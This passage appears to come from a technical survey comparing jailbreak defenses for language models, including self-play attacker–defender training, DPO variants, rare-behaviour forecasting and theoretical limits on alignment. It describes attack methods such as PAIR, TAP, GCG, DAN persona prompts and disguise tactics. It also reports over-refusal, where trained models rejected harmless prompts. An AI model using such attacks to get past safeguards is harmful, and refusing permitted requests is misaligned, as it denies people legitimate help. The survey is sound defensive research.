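In experiments, the trained models fell short of the ideal. Liu and colleagues report that by the end of training, the defender answered harmlessly in nearly 100% of its games against the attacker. But the five models they trained still gave harmful answers to between 21.4% and 53.9% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, the dataset of tactics collected from real users. Training against an attacker can therefore leave a defender vulnerable to prompts that attacker never writes.

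### The same training with and without an attacker

Self-RedTeam includes a defender-only baseline that applies the same reinforcement learning to a fixed set of prompts. The model samples its own answers in both cases, so the two differ mainly in their prompts.

The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. The prompts came from 26,000 plain requests in WildJailbreak. In self-play, half went to the defender unchanged and half went through the attacker first. Each model in the table also trained on 30,000 harmless examples, with answers written by the original model, to preserve its conversational ability. The figures are attack success rates on stored jailbreaks. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without restrictions. Other researchers prepared the HarmBench attacks, mostly against other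 models.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play | HarmBench, fixed prompts | HarmBench, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
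| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play improved every model's results on WildJailbreak, by between 4.5 and 19.2 percentage points. It made almost no difference on DAN for four of the five models, and the results on HarmBench were mixed. The attacker therefore helped most reliably on the test closest to the training data, since WildJailbreak was also the source of the plain requests used in training.

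Reinforcement learning on fixed, plain requests, with no attacker, substantially reduced failures on jailbreaks. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B failed on 74.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks and 21.7% of the DAN prompts. Afterwards, it failed on 50.5% and 10.4%.

Self-play looks better when the harmless examples are left out of training. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on DAN was then 12.2% with fixed prompts and 4.0% with self-play, and the two smaller Qwen models also did better with self-play. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, with attack success rising from 19.7% to 24.6%. But without the harmless examples, both kinds of training damaged ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 36.9% to 22.5% with fixed prompts and 21.0% with self-play. So training against an evolving attacker can help a model resist a broader range of attacks, but most of that extra breadth disappeared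 when the researchers included harmless examples to keep the model useful.

The comparison doesn't settle whether an attacker has to evolve. Liu and colleagues describe the baseline as training against static attacks, but its prompts were WildJailbreak's plain requests, so the comparison is between training with jailbreaks and training without them. A developer choosing between stored jailbreaks and a live attacker would also want results from a defender trained on the stored jailbreaks. Self-play also processed 50% more training samples, but that increase matches the number of attacker turns. The extra samples may therefore be the attacker's, in which case the defender trained on no more samples than in the baseline.

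WildGuard labelled the training games and also scored some of the tests, so the models might have learned to produce harmful outputs that it misses. To check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier labelling the games and scored it with WildGuard as before. Eight of the 11 safety measures improved further, so WildGuard's errors probably don't explain most of the gain.

### Evolving opponents keep the attacks varied

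There is stronger evidence that a changing defender produces more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context. Against the changing defender in self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%.

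The effective number of tactics, $2^H$, summarizes how attacks are spread across tactics, where $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed opponent. Self-play was also 17.8% ahead on a measure based on the meaning of the attacks.

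This collapse is a practical problem for anyone who trains an attacker on one frozen model and stores its output. Once the attacker finds an attack that works, it has no incentive to try others unless the defender learns to resist that one.

Most of the 17.8% seems to come from avoiding this collapse, since self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those of the model before any attack training. They did contain wording that the original model would rarely have produced. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 8.6 on the original attacks and 24.7 on those from self-play. (The main text gives 8.6 as the figure for the attacker with a fixed opponent, while the appendix gives it for the original model.)

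The tactics may also help explain the DAN results. The five most common ones in self-play were playing down the request, adding context, implying the harm, giving the request a moral purpose and using coded language, which together made up 99% of the attacks. Adopting an unrestricted persona is one of the 35 listed tactics, but the attacker almost never used it. A defender trained on these attacks would have had little practice with the kind of prompt in DAN.

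### AdvGame uses two models and a DPO loss

Paulus and colleagues also train attacker and defender at the same time, but as separate models with separate weights. Their method is called AdvGame, and its main version uses DPO. For each plain request $s$, the attacker $\rho$ writes two disguised prompts. The defender $\pi$ writes two answers to each, and a judge model picks the better one. The defender minimizes

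$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\;x\sim\rho(\cdot\mid s),\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other. Inside the brackets is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. In the coverage theorems, $\rho$ was a fixed distribution over prompts. Here it is a language model that changes throughout training. The attacker has a DPO loss of its own, in which the two prompts are the pair.

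The judge picks the answer that better deflects a harmful request, ideally by offering safe information on a related subject, and the more helpful answer to a harmless one. The attacker's goal is the reverse, to get help with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones. A separate check discards any prompt that has lost the meaning of the original request.

Paulus and colleagues deliberately made this game non-zero-sum. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender did badly, so it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The researchers instead reward the attacker only when the defender gives a coherent answer of the wrong kind, so gibberish doesn't count as a win.

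They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain requests from WildJailbreak, then tested the trained models with three established adaptive attacks. These were PAIR, TAP (which rewrites requests as PAIR does, but in a branching search) and GCG, this time run directly on each trained model. They also had AdvGame's trained attacker write ten prompts for each request. All the attacks used requests from HarmBench.

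| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

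The PAIR and TAP columns are among the best evidence for adversarial prompts, because these attacks adjust to the finished model and their requests come from a different dataset than the training prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's general abilities barely changed. However, the attacks ran at their default settings, and nobody designed a new one against AdvGame. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they studied by tailoring attacks to them.

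Paulus and colleagues also retested Self-RedTeam with GPT-4o as the judge. On DAN, they measured an attack success rate of 36.3% for Qwen2.5-7B both before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Both groups tested versions of the same model trained with the same method, so whether self-play appears to help against DAN may depend on the choice of judge.

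### How much of the gain comes from an attacker that learns?

AdvGame differs from ordinary DPO in its prompts, its answers and its judge. Paulus and colleagues changed these parts one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, with these attack success rates on stored jailbreaks:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
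| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the prompts and answers | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker in the third row learns only the required output format, but it still writes new prompts throughout training. Letting it learn more than the format made a difference of 0.4 percentage points on HarmBench and 8.1 points on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak difference is substantial, but the version with a fixed attacker still lowered the rate there by 53 points, compared with 61 for the full method.

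An attacker that never changes draws its prompts from the same distribution throughout training, so a developer could generate them all beforehand and store them for offline training, as long as there were enough to avoid repetition. On this evidence, most of AdvGame's benefit doesn't depend on attacks that respond to the defender. It could come from the many disguised prompts, the recent answers, or the judge. No version was trained on plain requests alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the disguises contributed.

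Changing the judge had a larger effect than keeping the attacker fixed. In the full method, the judge chooses between two answers. When it scored each answer separately instead, training rewards were higher, but the models did worse on outside tests. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit scoring mistakes, and they interpret the higher rewards from a smaller judge the same way. New attacks are therefore of limited use if the answers are poorly labeled.

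### Sampling from a slightly older model

In the full method, running averages of the attacker's and defender's weights generate the prompts and answers, which makes them slightly off-policy. When the current models generated them instead (last row of the table), attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. This is surprising if you expect strictly on-policy answers to give a model broad safety. Keeping the attacker fixed raised attack success far less.

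Paulus and colleagues suggest that strictly on-policy training overfits to the latest changes and becomes unstable, while averaging smooths those changes out. That is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The averaged models generate both the prompts and the answers, so either could explain the gap. The researchers also use the averaged defender as the finished model. Without averaging, they would have tested the final weights from a noisier run, which alone may explain part of the gap.

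The result isn't evidence for a stored dataset either. The stated averaging rate is 0.95. If this has its usual meaning, the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and is about 20 steps behind the current model, in a run of up to 1,000 steps. (The printed formula applies the 95% to the new weights instead, which would leave almost no delay.) Answers from 20 steps ago are much closer to the current model than answers collected before training.

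Another version of AdvGame gave the opposite result. It replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares answers within a group.

| Loss | Who writes prompts and answers | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Current models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| DPO | Running averages | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| GRPO | Current models | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| GRPO | Running averages | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

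With GRPO and averaged models, the attack success rate on DAN was far higher than the 36.3% before training. The difference from DPO makes sense, because GRPO's updates assume that the current model wrote the answers, whereas the DPO loss can use a pair from any source. Whether strictly on-policy sampling helps therefore depends on the loss. It doesn't explain AdvGame's breadth, since the best version doesn't use it. That version uses recent answers to a large supply of disguised prompts, with labels from a judge that compares answers directly.

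### Refusing harmless prompts that look like attacks

Training against disguised harmful requests can make a model refuse harmless requests that are similarly disguised. After AdvGame training, the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 100.0% to 94.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words but are not disguised, so XSTest did not reveal the problem.

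Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%. If this kind of distrust were the only cause, the model would have stopped answering the same proportion of harmful prompts as of harmless ones, and the rate would have fallen only to about 41%. Most of the improvement therefore reflects some ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Paulus and colleagues blame the weaker Llama attacker, which they think couldn't write enough convincing harmless prompts to train on. They mention that adding such prompts from elsewhere is a known remedy, but they left it out to keep the experiment clean. A low attack success rate can be misleading if the model also refuses harmless prompts. The GRPO version on Llama reduced the rate to 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, but answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains attacker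 and defender in alternating rounds, reduced the rate to 0.1% on WildJailbreak but answered only 11.2% of its harmless prompts.

In Self-RedTeam, private reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B comply with many more harmless prompts. The self-play model complied with 52.8% of them when trained with neither private reasoning nor the added harmless examples, 85.2% with private reasoning alone, and 93.6% with both. However, Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8% when they trained their own copy with the public code.

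### Should the attacker and defender share weights?

The two groups disagree about using one model as both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues prefer it partly because it needs less memory. They also argue that a model attacking itself will find its own weaknesses, while a defender trained against a separate attacker may overfit to that attacker's particular attacks.

Paulus and colleagues object that training one model as both attacker and defender updates the same weights toward conflicting goals. Safety training may make the attacker refuse to write attacks, as happened with Llama. In a sample of 4,527 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues regard this as a quirk of Llama, which already refuses readily, and point out that its defender still improved.

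The more serious objection, from Paulus and colleagues, is that a finished model that can write effective attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Anyone who obtains a Self-RedTeam model's weights also has its attacker. Liu and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend instructions that block the attack format, a separate safety classifier and restricted access to the weights. All of these protect the model from outside, so the safety training itself doesn't solve the problem. Using separate models for attack and defense lets a developer release the defender and keep the attacker private.

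Neither group compared shared and separate weights with everything else the same. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rates under PAIR were 37.2% and 15.0%. But the GRPO version also uses a different judge and isn't zero-sum, so the weights may explain little of the difference.

### Attacks outside the attacker's range

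Both games consist of a single prompt and a single answer, and models trained this way remain vulnerable over a longer conversation. Liu and colleagues tested their models with X-Teaming, which plans an attack and spreads it over several turns. They used 50 harmful requests, with ten plans per request and three turns per plan. The attack success rate fell from 88% to 62% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 76% to 66% for Qwen2.5-14B. The last two drops amount to four and five requests. The success rate of PAIR, which sends one prompt at a time, fell by about half against the largest model, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

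Another gap is strings of tokens that no person would write. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, and GCG, which uses such strings, still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both trained models. On Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam resisted GCG slightly better than AdvGame but was five times as vulnerable to PAIR. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their defense to readable attacks and suggest that a filter for improbable text could catch the rest.

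Adversarially generated prompts can fail to cover even readable attacks. AdvGame training lowered the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN, but by nine tenths on WildJailbreak. The persona prompts in DAN had been public for years, and a developer could have quickly added them to a fixed dataset.

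## Can a model be made safe against attacks that training never sampled?

Training on stored attacks misses some harmful answers, and so does training against an attacker that keeps writing new attacks. How much this matters depends on how rare those answers are and whether someone can find a prompt that makes the model likely to give them.

### Answers too rare to sample

Suppose that once in a million times, a model answers the stop-sign question with the short story that names a tool. The chance that none of 100,000 training samples contains the story is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. But in 100 million answers to the question, the model would write the story about 100 times. A developer would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

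An average failure rate of one in a million can also describe two different models. The first has the same risk on every prompt, so an attacker needs about a million tries. The second always complies on one prompt in a million and is safe on the rest. Random sampling can't easily distinguish them, since 100,000 prompts would miss the failure in either model about 90% of the time. But an attacker who finds a prompt the second model fails on needs only one try. Jailbreaks work this way, by using prompts that make a rare answer likely.

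### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks before they appear. It starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability is more informative than a single test, because a prompt that has failed to jailbreak a model may still have a 1% chance of succeeding on the next try.

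They then define three measures for a set of $n$ prompts. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each prompt once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. If every prompt has a probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is about 10% for 100,000 prompts and almost 100% for ten million.

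All three measures depend mostly on the riskiest prompts, which a small test may not include. To estimate the measures, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

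For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the worst prompt's $-\log p$ by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast for the worst prompt is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000, so a model that looked safe in the test would probably have a prompt that works about once in 60 tries.

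The researchers tested the method on 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They measured the risk on four Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over the main range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Typical prompts were a poor guide to the worst ones. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

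Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. A developer could use a thousand plain wordings of the stop-sign question to forecast the worst of 100,000 plain wordings, but the forecast wouldn't apply to the encoded version unless the test prompts included encoded ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and point out that a direct search for the worst prompt can miss a behavior by trying the wrong prompts,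 or find one so rare that it would never come up in use.

### Behaviors that training weakens but doesn't remove

If an answer is rare enough, training that makes it a thousand times rarer might seem to solve the problem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it barely slows an attacker down. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

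$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone has entered a prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad part against the good part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

An attacker therefore wants sentences that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part. Each one counts as evidence that the bad part produced the text, so the model continues in the same style.

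The theorem needs two assumptions. The bad part must remain bad after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma$ on a scale from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). It must also remain distinguishable from the good part, so that each new sentence sampled from it adds more than $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds on average. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score on its next sentence below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

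$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The logarithm makes this a pessimistic result. If $\beta=5$, $\alpha=10^{-6}$, and each sentence adds exactly $\beta$, the bad part has a weight of about 2% after two of the attacker's sentences, 77% after three, and 99.8% after four. If further training cuts $\alpha$ by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same 1.4 sentences to the guaranteed length.

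The theorem depends only on the finished model's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it applies whether a developer used stored pairs, fresh answers or a live attacker. Wolf and colleagues also suspect that preference training increases $\beta$ while reducing $\alpha$, which would make the bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat version of Llama 2 13B as for the version without that training.

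They tested the mechanism on the chat version. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, sampled text from it, and used that text to prompt the original model. The original model's average behavior turned bad after about three sentences, close to the prediction from the fitted values. A standard system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, delayed the change by about one sentence.

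### Where the mixture argument may fail

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture by itself assumes little. The conditions on the bad part are harder to meet. If the good part has learned that users often write hostile text and that the assistant then refuses, it will give the attacker's prompt almost the same probability as the bad part does, and the prompt will hardly change the odds between the two. Recovery examples, which show a refusal after a harmful start, could have the same effect for text inside an answer.

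Wolf and colleagues show that a similar result holds if the difference between the two parts shrinks slowly as the prompt gets longer. But if all the attacker's sentences together always add less than $\log(1/\alpha)$ to the log-odds of the bad part, the good part remains more likely, and reducing $\alpha$ would protect the model. Nobody has measured whether this limit holds for a safety-trained model faced with dangerous requests, because the experiments covered agreeableness and opinions on immigration.

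The researchers also made their estimates using fine-tuned copies in place of the bad part, since there is no known way to extract it from a real model. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, although the researchers say the argument extends to longer units with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem assumes that only the prompt can change the model's behavior, so it doesn't apply to methods that adjust internal activations while the model writes. A limit on prompt length could also prevent the attacker from using the required number of sentences.

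### More ways to do harm than to refuse

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as removing a stop sign, and a query, which is the wording around it. A jailbreak changes the query and keeps the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that preference training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible.

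The second assumption follows from the formula for the ideal RLHF model, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a positive number. Any harmful answer the reference model can produce therefore remains possible after training. Su and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this, because it ties the trained model to the reference model.

They say that a prompt has jailbroken the model if harmful answers together get a probability of at least $p$. They then treat the model's whole distribution over $n$ possible answers as a point in a space, and assume that an attacker can move this point a distance $\epsilon$ toward the harmful region. A jailbreak then exists with a probability of at least

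$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big),\qquad a_\epsilon\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon$$

where $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful answers and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probability over the different models that training might produce. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely those models cluster in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, compared with points spread evenly over the whole space.

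Su and colleagues emphasize the role of $|E_h|$, the number of harmful answers. The safe region is small because there are many ways to write a harmful answer and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones. If there are 10,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, with $p=1\%$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, then $a_\epsilon$ is 2 and $\Phi(2)$ is about 0.977. If the models are spread evenly, $\gamma_s=1$ and a jailbreak exists for at least 97.7% of them.

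But safety training is meant to concentrate models in an extremely safe area, which Su and colleagues explicitly rule out in their assumptions. In this example the bound drops below zero, and so guarantees nothing, once $\gamma_s$ exceeds 44. Suppose training reliably produces models that give at least half of their probability to one particular refusal. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, only one evenly spread point in $2^{10{,}000}$ would do that. If even a small share of the trained models were out of the attacker's reach, $\gamma_s$ would be astronomically large. The bound is therefore too weak to support the heading of their theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

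The theorem also assumes that an attacker who rewords a request can move the model's output by $\epsilon$, but a developer wants to know how far rewording can move it after training. Su and colleagues note that their framework may not cover conversations with several turns.

### Changing the reference model's prompt

Their proposed remedy works with stored preference pairs. When a prompt $x$ is harmful, the reference model instead gets a version $x_s$ that begins with a request to follow ethical standards. The DPO loss becomes

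$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_s)}\right]\right)$$

Suppose the added request makes the reference model's refusal ten times as likely and its harmful answer a tenth as likely. The difference inside the square brackets then starts at $-\log 100$, or about −4.6, whereas in ordinary DPO it starts at 0. Training has to make up this deficit before the loss falls to DPO's starting level. The deficit acts like SafeDPO's margin, except that its size depends on how much the added request changes the reference model's behavior.

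Su and colleagues call this version E-DPO. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the harmful prompts in a public preference dataset, then trained a public SFT model on that dataset. They tested the trained model with plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The table gives attack success rates averaged over all eleven conditions.

| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5% | 40.1% |
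| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% |

E-DPO did at least as well as DPO against every kind of attack. The improvement was modest, and more than a third of the HarmBench attempts still succeeded. On that benchmark, ordinary DPO made five of the ten attacks more successful than before training. Also adding the ethical request to harmless prompts made the model less safe, so the method depends on labelling harmful prompts correctly.

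### Training on internal representations

Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defenses. A developer could respond by intervening when the model processes a request's harmful content, rather than trying to cover attacks. The model has to process that content to write a harmful answer, however the request is worded.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train the model so that its hidden embeddings for harmful text move away from those of the original model, and it can no longer continue that text properly. The training also keeps the embeddings for harmless text close to what they were. Latent adversarial training attacks the hidden embeddings instead of the prompt. Each step searches for a small change to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Both methods can work from a stored set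 of harmful requests and answers, without anyone writing new jailbreak prompts.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compares both with Self-RedTeam on two models. In the table, the two attack columns give attack success rates, and the other two give the share of harmless prompts the model answered.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
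|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 67.5% | 54.0% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 21.3% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 31.2% | 5.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latent adversarial training | 13.8% | 1.0% | 82.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 48.4% | 21.7% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
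| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 86.5% | 36.3% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Latent adversarial training | 22.8% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 55.2% |

Latent adversarial training protected best against both kinds of attack, but it left Llama unfit for release as a chatbot. Llama answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4%) afterwards, down from 92.4%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.7% to 9.7%.

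Despite the collapse on XSTest, Llama still answered 82.4% of the disguised harmless prompts. If it had become less willing to answer any disguised prompt, harmful or not, the WildJailbreak attacks would still have succeeded about 57% of the time instead of 13.8%. So it could tell harmful from harmless requests in long, disguised prompts, but it apparently treated almost any short prompt with an alarming word as harmful.

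Circuit breakers helped Llama much more than Liu and colleagues' description of a modest improvement suggests. The attack success rate on DAN fell to 5.0%, far below Self-RedTeam's 21.3%, and the model remained willing to answer harmless questions. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for Self-RedTeam's training. Circuit breakers had almost no effect on Qwen, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the method's sensitivity to a model's architecture and to details such as which layers to train.

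These results come from the developers of a competing method, so either rival might do better with better settings. The attacks were also static. An attacker who knew about the circuit breakers could look for prompts that produce harmful text without triggering them, and this test doesn't measure how hard that would be.

### Learning to follow a written policy

The other way to avoid having to cover attacks in training is to teach the model the rule instead of examples of breaking it. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 for its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The model learns the text of a safety policy in training, then works out how the policy applies to each request. The hope is that a model that knows why it should refuse the stop-sign question will recognize the question in an encoding it was never trained to refuse.

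*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a written policy, but trains the model to act on it without having to reason about it explicitly. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. A frozen copy of the model being trained then corrects that model's freshly sampled answers, as in OPSA, except that the copy sees the full policy instead of a short instruction.

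They also filter out requests that the model already handles well. For each request, they compare two answers, one from the model alone and one from the copy with the policy. They calculate the average log probability per token that the model gives to each answer, and subtract the second from the first. If the model's own answer averages −0.3 and the policy-guided answer −1.5, the score is 1.2, which means the policy would change the model's behavior considerably. If the model already refuses in much the same words, the score is close to zero. Training uses only the requests with the highest scores.

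The policy generates the requests itself, without any existing safety dataset, so the training prompts didn't include the jailbreaks in the test sets, though some of the generated wording may have resembled them. The table averages the results over Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Fortress is another collection of adversarial prompts, and lower figures are better on both attack benchmarks.

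| Training | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest harmless prompts answered | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.6% | 46.6% | 94.3% | 43.7% |
| None added, policy in the prompt | 22.9% | 23.1% | 78.8% | 44.5% |
| SFT on stored answers | 9.2% | 11.9% | 78.3% | 34.9% |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 10.2% | 11.4% | 82.5% | 43.1% |
| PolicyAlign | 9.4% | 10.0% | 89.7% | 43.7% |

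The stored answers were safe demonstrations that the strong language model had written in advance. SFT on this fixed set protected the models almost as well as the two online methods did, and it was marginally the best on WildJailbreak. Fresh sampling therefore wasn't what made the models resist unfamiliar jailbreaks, but it did reduce the side effects. PolicyAlign answered 11 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than SFT, and it preserved mathematical ability, where SFT lost nearly nine points. The difference may also be partly due to the source of the answers, because the SFT models imitated a stronger model while PolicyAlign corrected the model's own writing.

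Training on the policy also worked much better than putting the policy in the prompt, even though PolicyAlign learns from a copy of the model that has the policy in its prompt. This is probably because the copy only had to guide the model on the generated requests, where following the policy was comparatively easy. The trained model would then have carried its refusals over from those requests to new disguises, although a model reading the policy often complies with disguised requests.

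### Reasoning before refusing

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, suspect that ordinary refusals involve hardly any reasoning. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the output of individual attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. They then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that were most useful for telling true answers from false ones. Accuracy on the reasoning task fell to about chance, but the classifiers could still separate safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly.

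This shows that the two abilities depend on different parts of the network, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence that refusals are superficial. The reasoning classifiers started at only a little over 60%, so there wasn't much accuracy to lose. Telling a safe answer from an unsafe one is also easier than recognizing a well-disguised request.

The remedy is to train on written reasoning. Each example contains a request, an explanation of whether and why it is harmful, and then the answer. The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B after different kinds of SFT.

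| Training | Unmodified requests | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 65.1% | 18.7% | 0.7% | 60.5% |
| General examples | 69.8% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 64.1% |
| General examples with reasoning | 63.4% | 52.7% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| Safety examples | 43.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Safety examples with reasoning | 14.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.8% |

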